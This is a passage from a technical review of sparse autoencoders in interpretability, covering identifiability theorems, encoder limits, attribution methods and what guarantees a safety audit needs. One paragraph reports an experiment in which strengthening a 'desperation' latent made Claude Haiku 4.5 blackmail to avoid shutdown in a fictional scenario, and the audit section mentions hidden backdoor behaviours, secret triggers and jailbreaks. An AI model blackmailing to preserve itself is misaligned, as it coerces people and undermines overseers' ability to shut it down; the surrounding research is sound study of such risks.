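Nelson and colleagues also compare the codes that two SAEs assign to the same activation. They call a type of SAE nearly identifiable if independent runs on unlimited data give dictionaries within ε_D of each other, and codes within ε_z for almost every activation, once the latents of one SAE are reordered and their signs flipped where necessary. The definition doesn't mention true features, so researchers can test it on real networks. It sets no limit on the two tolerances, so it is informative only when they are small.

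Their Theorem 3.2 shows that a stable dictionary doesn't guarantee stable codes. For some dictionaries, any continuous encoder with at most k active latents has an alternative that meets the same error limit but activates different latents on some inputs.

For k = 2, the atoms could be (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.89, 0.45) and (0.45, 0.89). The activation (1, 1) is the sum of the first two atoms and also 0.75 times the sum of the other two. Two runs could both learn this dictionary and reconstruct (1, 1) perfectly, yet have no active latent in common.

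This is an existence theorem, and its proof uses an unusual dictionary whose atoms all lie in a k-dimensional subspace. With 40 active latents and 768-dimensional activations, an SAE with this dictionary could reconstruct at most 40 of the 768 dimensions. The paper's abstract says that SAEs are shown "theoretically" to be highly unstable, which is a stronger claim than the theorem supports. The theorem shows that comparing dictionaries is not enough, but it does not show that trained dictionaries have this defect.

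### When two runs must agree

The restricted isometry property would rule out such dictionaries. Nelson and colleagues use their approximate version, aRIP, which has to hold only for combinations of latents found in the data. For any two activations, the latents active in either one form a set S of at most 2k atoms. The dictionary satisfies aRIP at level δ if, for every such S, multiplying by the dictionary changes the squared length of any code that uses only atoms in S by a factor between 1 − δ and 1 + δ.

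To measure this, let G be the matrix of inner products between the atoms in S. aRIP requires all its eigenvalues to be within δ of 1. Nelson and colleagues calculate the average squared distance of the eigenvalues from 1, which is

tr(G²)/|S| − 1

A fast approximation needs only one random vector per activation. It replaces the combined latents of two activations with the 2k latents that respond most strongly to a single activation, because these are likely to interfere most. The paper also adds the score to the training loss as a penalty.

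On activations from Pythia-160M, the penalty lowered the score from 0.183 to 0.114, while 80 random atoms in 768 dimensions would score about 0.10. Because the score is an average over 80 eigenvalues, it cannot rule out a single eigenvalue far from 1. A score of 0.114 means that δ is at least 0.34 for a typical set, but δ could still be above 1, in which case aRIP gives no guarantee.

Theorem 3.6 states that two SAEs have nearly the same dictionaries and codes if both meet these conditions:

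- They satisfy aRIP at some level δ below 1.
- For each atom, some two observed sets of active latents have only that atom in common, and no two atoms always occur together.
- When a given set of latents is active, their coefficients vary in all k directions.
- The activations are bounded, and the reconstruction error is below a strict limit for every one of them.

The proof resembles the earlier argument about planes that meet along atoms. Each set of k active latents spans a flat k-dimensional patch. If both SAEs accurately reconstruct the same varied activations, every patch of the first must lie close to a patch of the second. Two patches that share one atom meet along that atom's line, so matching the patches matches the atoms. Once the atoms match, aRIP implies that the codes are close too.

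Nelson and colleagues checked the proof in Lean after the paper was accepted and found that their original condition on varied coefficients was too weak. The coefficients must still vary among just the activations that also share a set of latents in the second SAE, so they replaced the condition with a stronger one. The Lean proof covers the matching of patches, atoms and codes, but not the step that derives this variation from the new condition.

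The theorem's limit on reconstruction error is far below the errors SAEs have in practice. For activations of length 1 and k = 40, the limit is at most about 0.007, even with the most favourable values for everything else. The constant that the proof guarantees is smaller by thousands of orders of magnitude. On Pythia-160M, a typical error was about 0.4. The theorem therefore indicates which properties should help, but it doesn't cover any SAE in the paper's tests on real activations.

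### Nearly perfect on synthetic data, not on Pythia

Nelson and colleagues tested three changes to the TopK SAE, adding them one at a time. AbsTopK keeps the k largest coefficients by absolute value and allows them to be negative. iSAE adds the aRIP penalty. iSAE-ME also replaces the single encoder pass with five, each correcting the code from the previous pass.

On synthetic data with 4,096 independent random atoms in 768 dimensions, the average similarity between matched atoms rose from 0.606 for TopK to 0.999 for iSAE-ME. Code overlap, the number of latents active in both SAEs divided by the number active in either, rose from 0.113 to 0.997. However, TopK was at a disadvantage because the true coefficients were negative as often as positive, and an SAE with only positive coefficients would have needed twice as many latents.

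The results for Pythia-160M were quite different:

| Variant | Squared error | Dictionary similarity | Code overlap | Code difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.166 | 0.813 | 0.398 | 0.492 |
| AbsTopK | 0.177 | 0.873 | 0.631 | 0.212 |
| iSAE | 0.179 | 0.858 | 0.526 | 0.256 |
| iSAE-ME | 0.148 | 0.797 | 0.375 | 0.297 |

iSAE-ME had the best reconstruction but a lower code overlap than plain TopK. The gap between those two is small. With 40 active latents per SAE, an overlap of 0.375 means that about 22 are shared, and 0.398 means about 23. The sizes of the coefficients also agreed better in iSAE-ME, as the last column shows (it gives the distance between matched codes relative to their length). But 22 shared latents out of 40 is a long way from the near-perfect agreement on synthetic data.

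AbsTopK, the simplest change, was the most stable variant on Pythia, with about 31 shared latents. The aRIP penalty reduced the overlap, although Theorem 3.6 suggests it should help. Nelson and colleagues suspect that training gets stuck in different places in different runs, and note that 4,096 latents may also be too few. The data could also be part of the reason, because their synthetic features were independent, unlike a language model's.

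### What a single encoder pass cannot compute

The extra encoder passes accounted for most of the difference on the synthetic data. An ordinary SAE computes each code in one pass instead of searching for the best one, and the accuracy it loses by doing so is called the amortisation gap. According to *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026), this gap is zero only if the encoder is flexible enough, and trained well enough, to return an optimal code every time.

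*Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) proves that a one-pass encoder cannot achieve optimal sparse recovery if there are more features than dimensions and at least two can be active together. This holds even when every activation has a unique sparse code that a better algorithm would find.

Suppose features i and j are both active, with strengths that vary independently. Latent i must return the strength of feature i regardless of the strength of feature j, so its encoder row must have an inner product of 1 with atom i and 0 with atom j. If every pair of features can occur together, the product ED of the encoder and decoder matrices must be the n × n identity matrix, which has rank n. But ED passes through only m dimensions, so its rank is at most m, and the requirement can't be met when n > m.

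This undermines part of Song and colleagues' theory. They explain the consistency of TopK SAEs by a "round-trip property", which requires the encoder to return z when given Dz, for every k-sparse z. The property implies that codes are unique, because if two codes gave the same activation, the encoder would have to return both. Hillar and Sommer's uniqueness theorem then applies. But the dimension count also covers TopK with k of 2 or more, so no one-pass encoder with more latents than dimensions has this property exactly. The high consistency of TopK SAEs in their experiments needs a different explanation.

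The theorem doesn't give the size of the gap, but the rank of ED implies a minimum for the interference. If each latent responds to its own atom with strength 1, its squared responses to the other atoms must average at least (n − m)/(m(n − 1)), the same quantity as in the Welch bound. For 4,096 atoms in 768 dimensions, this minimum is 0.00106. If 40 features are active with strength 1, and their interference is as often positive as negative, a typical latent's reading is then off by about 0.2. With roughly normal errors, about 30 of the 4,056 inactive latents would read above 0.5, compared with the 40 that should be active.

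O'Neill and colleagues report that more flexible encoders found the correct codes much more often on synthetic data with little extra computation, and produced more interpretable features on GPT-2.

### How many features a linear reading allows

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, calculate how much room a network needs if each feature has to be readable by a single inner product. They separate the linear representation hypothesis from a stronger claim that researchers often treat as the same. This is linear accessibility, which means that a linear probe can also recover each feature's strength. For n features with at most k active, the dimensions needed are, up to constants:

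- k · ln(n/k) if any decoding method is allowed
- at least (k²/ln k) · ln(n/k), and at most k² · ln n, if the decoding has to be linear

The upper bound for linear decoding uses random atoms. With enough dimensions, every pair of atoms has an inner product below ε/k, so k active features can shift any reading by less than ε. For the lower bound, Garg and colleagues use a theorem that a matrix with ones on the diagonal and small entries elsewhere must have high rank. They apply it to every large subset of the features to show that, with too few dimensions, some probe responds noticeably to many other features. The responses to k of those features can add up to a large error.

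The earlier figures from Barin-Pacela and colleagues for a million features with 100 active were about 920 dimensions for nonlinear recovery and 20,000 for linear. They match these formulas with the constants set to 1, but the constants can matter a great deal. With its own constants and an allowed error of 0.5, the random construction would take over two million dimensions, which is more than one per feature. The main lower bound doesn't strictly apply to this example, because it requires an allowed error above 2.2 and the features only range from −1 to 1.

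A direct calculation gives a lower bound on the number of dimensions, m, needed to read n on-or-off features linearly. If each probe is scaled to respond to its own feature with strength 1, the table of every probe's response to every feature has rank at most m, so its squared entries average at least 1/m. When 100 features are active, a probe would sometimes be wrong if the other 99 could together raise or lower its reading by 1. Avoiding these errors limits the average squared entry to about 1/99² + 1/n. For a million features, m must therefore be at least about 9,700, so a model with 4,096 dimensions can't make them linearly readable in every combination of 100.

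Garg and colleagues show that adding a bias and an increasing activation function to each probe doesn't help, so the limit also covers ReLU encoders. It doesn't strictly cover TopK, because TopK compares latents with one another. The limit applies to the worst combination, but for typical random combinations much of the interference cancels, and the number of dimensions needed grows roughly in proportion to k instead of k².

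### New combinations of features

The dimension count assumed that every pair of features occurs together. If some pairs never do in the training data, a one-pass encoder can be perfect on that data and fail when those pairs appear later. Suppose three features have the atoms (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−0.71, −0.71), and that in training the first two occur together but the third always occurs alone. A ReLU SAE that uses these atoms in both its encoder and decoder recovers every training code exactly.

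If the first and third features occur together, each with strength 1, the activation is (0.29, −0.71), and the encoder returns (0.29, 0, 0.29) instead of (1, 0, 1). The dictionary is still perfect, and a search for the non-negative code with the smallest sum that produces this activation would have returned (1, 0, 1).

Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested whether the encoder causes the failures of trained SAEs. In their synthetic data, one feature occurred only with features from the first half of the list during training and only with features from the second half during testing. They then kept the SAE's dictionary but replaced its encoder with FISTA, an iterative algorithm that searches for the best code for each activation.

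This barely helped, as the correlation between the codes and the true features was about 0.15 to 0.4 with either the encoder or the search. When FISTA used a dictionary from a classical learning method, the correlation was about 0.75 to 0.95, as long as the number of features was small. With the true dictionary, it stayed at 0.83 or higher on new combinations of features, for up to 10,000 features. Barin-Pacela and colleagues conclude that the learned dictionary is the bottleneck, because many of its atoms point in the wrong directions and even the best code for a wrong atom doesn't describe a true feature.

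TopK SAEs were an exception when there were only 100 features, because their dictionary was good and their encoder was the weaker part. Their atoms had an average cosine similarity of 0.93 to the true ones, and FISTA reached a correlation of about 0.87 using those atoms. But only about half of the latents the encoder activated were correct.

TopK lost its advantage at 5,000 features, where only 3% of the latents it activated were correct. The classical method also failed, with an average similarity of about 0.25 to the true atoms. However, these larger tests used only 5,000 training samples with ten active features each, so each feature appeared about ten times. Barin-Pacela and colleagues found that more data didn't help SAEs, even with 100,000 samples, but they tested this with only 100 features. The results at 5,000 features are therefore weak evidence about SAEs trained on hundreds of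 millions of tokens.

In the synthetic experiments of Nelson and colleagues, which used about 82 million samples for 4,096 features, the encoder was the bottleneck. The AbsTopK dictionaries from different runs had a similarity of 0.935. A search algorithm using these dictionaries gave codes with an overlap of 0.914, but the SAEs' own encoders reached only 0.487. With enough data and independent features, training seems to find good atoms, which exposes the limits of a single-pass encoder. On Pythia-160M, the search gave less consistent codes than the encoders for every variant, so a better search alone would not make those codes stable.

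Barin-Pacela and colleagues also tested their approach on real language models by training classifiers on the codes for eight text datasets. On Gemma 2 2B, the classifiers averaged 95.8% accuracy with codes from classical dictionary learning with FISTA, 94.6% with codes from a TopK SAE, and 95.6% with the raw activations. This shows that searching for each code is practical with 16,384 atoms, but the gain over the raw activations is only 0.2 percentage points. The datasets also don't test new combinations of concepts, because no public benchmark holds out known combinations in natural text.

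## Attributing a model's behaviour to learned features

A classifier trained on sparse codes can show what information the latents carry, but not which latents a language model's own output depends on. To find that out, researchers learn features with a dictionary method and then score them with an attribution method.

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, did this with Pythia-70M, a small language model. They trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on activations from every layer and wrote each activation as

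h = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₙdₙ + b + r

Each zᵢ is the strength of a latent, dᵢ is its unit-length atom, b is a learned constant vector, and r is the residual. Including r makes the equation exact, so the model's output stays the same. A researcher can then change one latent and observe the effect.

In one task, the model has to continue "The teacher" with "is" rather than "are". The output to explain is the log-probability of "are" minus that of "is". A latent's effect is the change in this number when the latent is set to the value it has for "The teachers". For tasks with no second prompt, the latent is set to zero instead.

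Measuring every effect directly would take one run per latent, so they estimate the effects from gradients. Let F(h) be the output as a function of the activation, and g its gradient at h. The estimated contribution of latent i, compared with switching it off, is

zᵢ(g · dᵢ)

One backward pass gives g, and with it the estimates for all the latents.

### Completeness and the residual

If F is linear, then

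F(h) − F(b) = z₁(g · d₁) + … + zₙ(g · dₙ) + g · r

The latents' scores therefore add up to the output minus its value at b, except for g · r, which is the residual's share. If F is not linear, integrated gradients (IG) can be used instead. It scales all the latents and the residual together from zero to their actual values, which moves the activation along a straight line from b to h. Completeness holds as it does for input features, so the scores of the latents and the residual add up to the full difference in output between b and h. The impossibility theorem for complete and linear methods also applies if the rest of the network could be any function from a rich enough class.

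The latents' scores depend on how the residual is treated. Suppose the activation is a single number, h = 1, the output is h², and b is 0. One latent supplies 0.9 of the activation and the residual supplies 0.1. If both grow from 0 together, IG gives the latent 0.9 and the residual 0.1. If the residual stays at 0.1 while the latent grows, the latent gets 1 − 0.01 = 0.99. If the user drops the residual, the latent gets 0.9² = 0.81. Completeness holds in all three cases, but the scores sum to the difference between a different pair of outputs in each.

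A small residual can also have a large effect. A residual with 4% of an activation's squared length has a fifth of the activation's length, and all of that could lie along g. Marks and colleagues report residuals with 1–15% of the variance. When they removed the residuals from the main vector that every layer takes as input and adds to, the model's performance fell severely.

Fewer than 100 latents and residuals accounted for most of the model's performance on the agreement tasks, but nobody can interpret the residuals. The circuit that Marks and colleagues labelled by hand, for sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", had 86 parts and accounted for only 21% of the model's performance.

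### The error of the first-order estimate

Switching off latent i moves the activation from h to h − zᵢdᵢ. The true change in output is the integral of the slope along the way:

F(h) − F(h − zᵢdᵢ) = ∫₀^zᵢ ∇F(h − t dᵢ) · dᵢ dt

The estimate uses the slope at h for the whole distance. If the gradient is Lipschitz with constant L, it can change by at most Lt over a distance t, so the error is at most

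∫₀^zᵢ Lt dt = L zᵢ² / 2

For L = 0.1 and an activation of 4, the error is at most 0.8. An estimate of 1 means the true effect is between 0.2 and 1.8, but with an estimate of 0.5 the true effect could be positive or negative. Doubling the activation doubles the estimate but quadruples the bound to 3.2, so the latents with the highest scores will often have the loosest bounds.

When several latents are switched off at once, the length of their combined contribution replaces zᵢ in the bound. Switching off ten latents, each of strength 4, gives a bound of 8 if their atoms are at right angles to each other and 80 if they all point the same way.

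L is rarely known, or even finite, for a real network. Marks and colleagues instead compared the estimates with true effects. The estimates were accurate except in the earliest layers, where they were too low, so the researchers switched to integrated gradients with ten steps.

If only one latent changes, IG gives its exact effect in the limit of many steps. Scoring a whole layer together takes much less compute, but then all the latents change at once. The joint scores sum to the total effect, but a latent's score is not the effect of removing it alone, just as neither refusal phrase's score was the effect of deleting that phrase.

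### Exact sums in attribution graphs

In Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues get exact sums in another way, by replacing the model's MLP blocks, which process each token position separately, with a cross-layer transcoder. This resembles an SAE but predicts the blocks' outputs instead of reconstructing their inputs. Each latent reads the activation at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

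The replacement using the largest transcoder for an 18-layer model gave the same most likely next token as the original only about half the time on prompts chosen to exclude easy predictions. Ameisen and colleagues therefore add the replacement's errors back as constants for each prompt. They also freeze the attention pattern, which sets how much each token position draws from the others, and the factors that normalise activations. The result matches the original model exactly on that prompt.

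The computation between one latent and the next is now linear, so a latent's input, before its threshold, is the exact sum of contributions from earlier latents, token embeddings and errors. The arrows in an attribution graph represent these contributions.

The sums are exact only for the frozen model. In one example, the model is given the invented name "National Digital Analytics Group" and the first letter of its acronym, "N", and completes it with "DAG". The word "National" has almost no influence in the graph, probably because it acts by changing the attention pattern, which the method holds fixed. Tracing also stops at the errors, since they have no incoming arrows. In another example graph, 61% of the influence on the output came from the prompt's tokens, and the rest came from errors.

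Ameisen and colleagues tested the graphs by changing latents in the original model. The predicted influence of one latent on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the first. One layer after a change, the responses of the frozen model and the original had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew over later layers. They compared the frozen model to a Taylor approximation, which is exact at one point and less accurate further away.

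A group from five organisations (Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues) has since replicated and extended the method. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) is a software library for finding and checking such circuits.

### Two attributions for one model

Even exact scores depend on the code, and an activation can have more than one code. The earlier dictionary, for example, has atoms e₁, e₂ and (e₁ + e₂)/√2. If the output is a₁ + a₂, the sum of the activation's two entries, then the output at the activation (1, 1) is 2, and the gradient is (1, 1) everywhere.

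| Code | Scores |
|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) |
| (0, 0, √2) | (0, 0, 2) |

If the atoms stand for "French", "legal" and "French contract", the first attribution gives equal credit to "French" and "legal", and the second gives all the credit to "French contract". Both attributions use the same model, activation and dictionary. Neither has any approximation error, because there is no residual and the output is linear.

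Experiments on the model can't show which is right. Removing "French" from the first code moves the activation to (0, 1) and lowers the output by 1, as its score predicts. Removing "French contract" from the second moves the activation to (0, 0) and lowers the output by 2, again as predicted.

For a fixed dictionary and a linear output, two codes a distance ε apart give scores that differ by at most ε times the length of g. Conditions that make codes nearly unique therefore also make attributions nearly unique. The retraining experiments on Pythia-160M showed that real SAEs are far from this near-uniqueness.

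The choice of dictionary method can change the explanation too. Ameisen and colleagues gave a model the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" and drew one graph using a separate transcoder for each layer and another using a cross-layer transcoder. The first graph had a seven-step chain consisting only of Copenhagen latents. The second reduced the chain to latents in the first layer. The shorter graph is easier to read, but it leaves out real steps if the model builds up the signal layer by layer.

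A model's behaviour can also be attributed to individual neurons. Marks and colleagues found that about 1,500 neurons accounted for only half of the model's performance on the agreement tasks, but they counted every coordinate of an activation as a neuron. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports that about 100 neurons from the MLP blocks are enough to control behaviour on the same benchmark. So finding a few latents that explain a behaviour is not evidence that the network computes with them rather than with neurons.

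### Counting the explanations of a small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) listed every explanation that fits for networks small enough to search, which nobody can do for a large model. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits in it, meaning parts of the network that always produce the right outputs when everything else is removed.

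They then assigned a logic gate to each neuron in these circuits. For instance, a neuron that adds the two inputs has the values 0, 1, 1 and 2 for the four possible input pairs. It computes OR if a researcher counts values above 0.5 as "on", and AND if the cutoff is 1.5. The 85 circuits had an average of 536 consistent interpretations each, or 45,543 in total.

Méloux and colleagues also started from two candidate algorithms and searched for them in the network. They tested each match with interchange interventions, in which they ran the network on two inputs, copied part of the activation from one run into the other, and checked whether the output changed as it should if the network implemented the algorithm. They found 159 ways to map the algorithms onto the network that passed every test, including some for each algorithm.

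The median number of circuit interpretations per network rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of interpretations, at least up to four gates.

These counts probably overstate the problem for language models. XOR has only four distinct inputs, which are too few to rule out many explanations, and adding an unimportant neuron to a working circuit can produce another working circuit. But the problem also occurs outside logic gates. A network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

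### Alignment maps that can do anything

The interchange test becomes even weaker if the algorithm's variables can correspond to any function of the activation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, study causal abstraction, the view that a network implements an algorithm if interventions on the two have matching effects. An alignment map recodes the activation reversibly so that each variable of the algorithm gets its own coordinates. They prove that if this map can be arbitrarily complex, every algorithm for a task matches every network, under five assumptions:

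- The possible inputs are countable, as finite texts are.
- Different inputs give different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

The second and third assumptions help to explain why. Since every input has its own activation, a map can work like a lookup table, identifying the input and writing the algorithm's variable into separate coordinates. An interchange can then create a combination that no real input produces. The reverse map can send that combination to any unused activation that leads to the output the algorithm predicts, so the map itself carries out the algorithm, whatever the network computes.

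Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps on Pythia models. The task was to complete "Kristi gave it to" with "Juana" in a text about Juana and Kristi. The maps reached 100% accuracy on interchange interventions even in networks with random weights, which can't do the task. These networks violate the fifth assumption, so the theorem doesn't cover this result.

The theorem guarantees only that a perfect map exists, not that it works on new data. Accuracy was low when the test used names absent from the map's training data. Testing on new kinds of input is therefore a useful check on a complex map.

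The theorem does not cover linear maps. In a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, linear maps came close to perfect accuracy only after the model had finished training. Latents correspond to fixed directions, so attributions to them are partly protected from this problem. But that protection depends on the linear representation hypothesis, which passing the interchange test doesn't prove.

### Interpretable latents from random networks

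Random networks are also a useful control for SAEs. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. A language model wrote a description of each latent, then used it to judge whether marked words in new texts activated the latent. In many settings, trained and random networks had similar scores, especially in larger models. The scores fell to near chance when every occurrence of a token got a new random vector.

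One possible reason is that the inputs already have a sparse structure. If h = Dz, multiplying by any matrix W gives

Wh = (WD)z

which is the same sparse code with different atoms. An SAE could recover z correctly from a random layer, and the latents could have accurate descriptions, even though the network had learned nothing. Heap and colleagues show with small simulations that random networks can preserve sparse structure or even strengthen it, but leave open which effect explains their results.

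Heap and colleagues did find that most latents in random networks responded to one or a few particular tokens at every depth, while latents in trained networks responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers. They say their results don't show that SAEs fail on trained models, but the results do mean that a high interpretability score can't establish that a latent reflects learned computation.

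### Recovered features that never activate

A latent's atom can match a true feature even if the latent stays off when that feature is present. Bal (2026) tested this in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, using a small network that compresses 32 known features into eight dimensions and represents 22 of them well. A good TopK SAE recovered all 22 by the usual standard, an absolute cosine similarity of at least 0.90. For two of them, the best-matching latent had a similarity above 0.999 but never fired when the feature was present.

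Both failures involved pairs of features that point in opposite directions. A single atom matched both features in a pair, but its latent could only be positive, so it fired for only one of them. Removing the latent had no effect on the other feature. Moving the activation in the atom's negative direction, however, strengthened that feature and had little effect on others. A latent that is useless for monitoring a feature can therefore still work for steering it.

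Steering worked, so Bal's description of these features as "causally inert" is too strong. The test also covered only the best-matching latent. Another latent with a slightly lower similarity, but pointing in the right direction, might fire for the second feature. If the comparison had taken sign into account, the original match would not have counted as a recovery.

The paper's abstract gives a much higher figure, up to 77% of recovered features, for a deliberately poor SAE. This represents 17 of 22 matched pairs, and only one of the 17 met the 0.90 standard. A more carefully controlled rerun gave 3 of 18. For a public SAE on GPT-2 Small, Bal lowered the standard to 0.5, and one of the seven concepts that passed had a latent that never fired. Seven concepts are too few to estimate a rate, but checking whether a latent fires takes only one pass through the encoder.

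### What an intervention can establish

Many of these problems matter less to someone who only wants to predict or control the model. Méloux and colleagues discuss the view that an explanation need not be unique if it serves such a purpose. For example, one person can truthfully report that removing "French" lowers an output by 1, while another truthfully reports that removing "French contract" lowers it by 2.

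In a practical example, Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to identify people's professions, using data in which gender predicted profession perfectly. A person then looked through the latents that affected the classifier and switched off those that seemed irrelevant to profession. On balanced data, accuracy rose from 61.9% to 88.5%, and the classifier's agreement with gender fell from 87.4% to 54.0%, close to chance. This improvement is real even though another SAE might have divided gender among different latents.

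An intervention can still mislead if it creates an activation that never occurs naturally. Suppose a₁ is 1 for French text and −1 for other text, a₂ is always 0, and the output is a₂, so the output never depends on whether the text is French. A latent with the atom (1, 1)/√2 tracks French through a₁. Changing the latent from its French value to its non-French value moves the activation from (1, 0) to (0, −1), and the output falls from 0 to −1. The intervention controls the output through a path that the model never uses on real text. Méloux and colleagues describe a debate about such "dormant pathways", in which defenders of the method replied that its explanations still allow prediction and control.

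The effect of an intervention on one prompt is also weak evidence of its effect on others. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) gives a preliminary example with two latents that both seem to represent "green". When the model had to name the colour of grass, suppressing the first latent changed the answer to "Red", and suppressing the second did nothing. But when the question was about the hex code for green, suppressing the second latent changed the answer to the code for blue.

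Descriptions of the latents were little help in predicting these effects. For ten groups of similar latents, another model predicted which latent in the group would change the answer to a given prompt. Using the texts that activate each latent most strongly, it scored 0.457, where 0 is perfect and random guessing averages 0.5. Adding the tokens each latent promotes and the later latents it connects to improved the score to 0.355.

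The same team studied several "desperation" latents in Claude Haiku 4.5, using a fictional scenario in which an AI could avoid a shutdown through blackmail. The model normally refuses. Strengthening one latent made it blackmail, and strengthening the others had no effect. This shows that strengthening the latent can cause the behaviour. It does not show whether the same latent would be the cause if the model blackmailed someone without that intervention, or whether suppressing it would be enough to prevent this.

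## Which guarantees answer the questions of a safety audit

The "desperation" experiment answered the question of whether strengthening a latent can make a model blackmail someone. An auditor deciding whether a large model is safe to release has several other questions, and answering most of them requires guarantees that nobody has proved.

### Six questions and the nearest theorems

| Question | Guarantee needed | Nearest theorem | What nobody can check on a large model |
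|---|---|---|---|
| Does this part of the prompt change the answer? | The effect of every replacement that matters | A confidence bound from random replacements | That the sampled replacements resemble the ones that matter |
| Does the model ever use a given cue? | No effect of the cue on any input | The sampling test of Bilodeau and colleagues, for one numerical feature near one input | The fastest rate at which the output can change |
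| Is a given concept represented? | A latent that matches the concept and fires whenever it is present | The recovery principle of Peng and colleagues, for common atoms | That activations are sparse sums of fixed atoms |
| Is the list of features complete? | No missing feature that affects the output | The uniqueness theorem of Garfinkle and Hillar | The number of true features and the spark of their dictionary |
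| Does the finding hold on deployment data? | Correct codes for new inputs | Unique codes under the restricted isometry property | Whether the dictionary has the property, and whether deployment adds new atoms |
| Does the feature cause the behaviour? | The effect of changing the feature, among activations that occur naturally | The bound Lz²/2 on the error of a gradient estimate | L, and whether the changed activation could occur naturally |

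An auditor doesn't need a theorem to learn the effect of one change to a prompt or a latent, because they can measure it by running the model. Questions with "ever" or "complete" in them are harder because they cover inputs the auditor hasn't run and features the auditor hasn't thought of.

Some conditions that an auditor can check already fail, such as the near-zero reconstruction error that the uniqueness theorems require.

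### Why absence is harder to show than presence

A single example can prove that a model does something. If replacing the name on a loan application changes the decision, the model uses the name, and anyone can repeat the test. It is harder to prove that the model never uses names, because that claim covers every possible application and each test checks only one.

Even a large number of random tests can miss rare failures. If an auditor runs a million random prompts and sees no dangerous answer, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than about three prompts in a million produce one. For a service that answers a billion prompts a day, that still allows up to about 3,000 dangerous answers a day, even if users write the same kinds of prompts as the auditor.

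The same difficulty arises inside the model, because absorption or the residual can hide a concept whose latent stays off.

Evidence of presence can also be wrong. When Bal compared 83 concepts with the atoms of a public SAE for GPT-2 Small, a handful of atoms were the closest match for dozens of unrelated concepts. But as with attribution scores, following a false lead does less harm than missing a real one.

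Under standard cryptographic assumptions, a developer can even hide a behaviour in some networks so well that no efficient test will find it.

### When the data change

Many guarantees about SAEs, including the near-uniqueness theorem of Nelson and colleagues, hold only for the distribution of data on which the SAE trained.

A guarantee that holds on training inputs can weaken or disappear in deployment. Suppose a latent's label is wrong for at most one training input in 10,000. If no input is more than 100 times as likely in deployment as in training, the label is wrong for at most 1% of deployment inputs. If some deployment inputs never occur in training, the label could be wrong for all of them. Auditors worry most about these inputs, such as secret triggers and new jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Even without an attacker, Dorrell's optimality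 conditions began to fail on text unlike the training data.

Rewording a sentence can change which latents are active. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, compared the 20 most active latents before and after a paraphrase in five families of language models. In the worst layer of GPT-2, about eight or nine of the 20 remained in the top 20 after one word was replaced by a synonym, and about two remained after a full rewording. For an SAE for Gemma 2 2B, the counts were about 15 and 10. Some of this change may be correct, since GPT-2's next-token prediction also changed for 21% of the one-word paraphrases.

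Ladner and Althoff also computed what may be the first certified bounds for the SAEs of a language model. For a given layer, they take a continuous region of activations around a sentence and its paraphrases. Bound propagation, the technique behind Verified SHAP, gives a number δ that no coordinate of the reconstruction error can exceed anywhere in the region. In layer 1 of GPT-2, δ was below 1. In later layers, δ was larger, but direct attacks also found larger errors there, so loose bounds are not the main reason for the increase.

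At layer 6, retraining an SAE to reduce the certified error lowered δ by about 90%, but only two or three of the 20 most active latents could be proven to stay in the top 20.

The certificate covers only activations inside regions that Ladner and Althoff built from a sample. Nobody has proved that every paraphrase produces activations inside those regions. Chaining the layers into a proof for the whole model would require the region at layer 6 to be about five times as large. Ladner and Althoff also point out that an SAE can reconstruct activations faithfully and still have no latent for an unsafe concept.

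*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) certifies attention weights. Its method can prove, for instance, that the same tokens keep the most attention under every change in a bounded set. This guarantee covers only one step of the computation, so the model's answer may still change.

### Sparse autoencoders against simple probes

Detecting harmful requests is a practical test of whether latents generalise to new data. In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained classifiers on the activations of Gemma 2 9B to recognise when a user wanted help with something harmful. They trained on 4,046 prompts and tested on 3,850 from other datasets, with jailbreaks that weren't in the training data. Some test prompts looked harmful but asked for something innocent, such as synonyms for the words in a dangerous request.

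A dense linear probe, which reads the whole activation, was nearly perfect on both sets. No single latent could fit even the training set. About 20 latents together fit it and also worked on similar prompts, but they did clearly worse on the new ones. Training the SAE further on chat data closed about half the gap.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found much the same on 113 classification tasks. They simulated a practitioner who picks the method that does best on validation data, first from five standard methods and then from those five plus SAE probes. With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner chose an SAE probe for 14 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. Adding SAE probes didn't help with scarce or unbalanced data either. On eight tasks where the test prompts differed from the training prompts, for example in language, SAE probes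 often generalised worse than logistic regression.

Irrelevant latents explain part of this. In a task to detect the phrase "living room", one of the probe's eight latents responded to materials for scientific experiments. Keeping only the latent with the most relevant description improved the probe on the shifted data, but the same pruning didn't help on another task.

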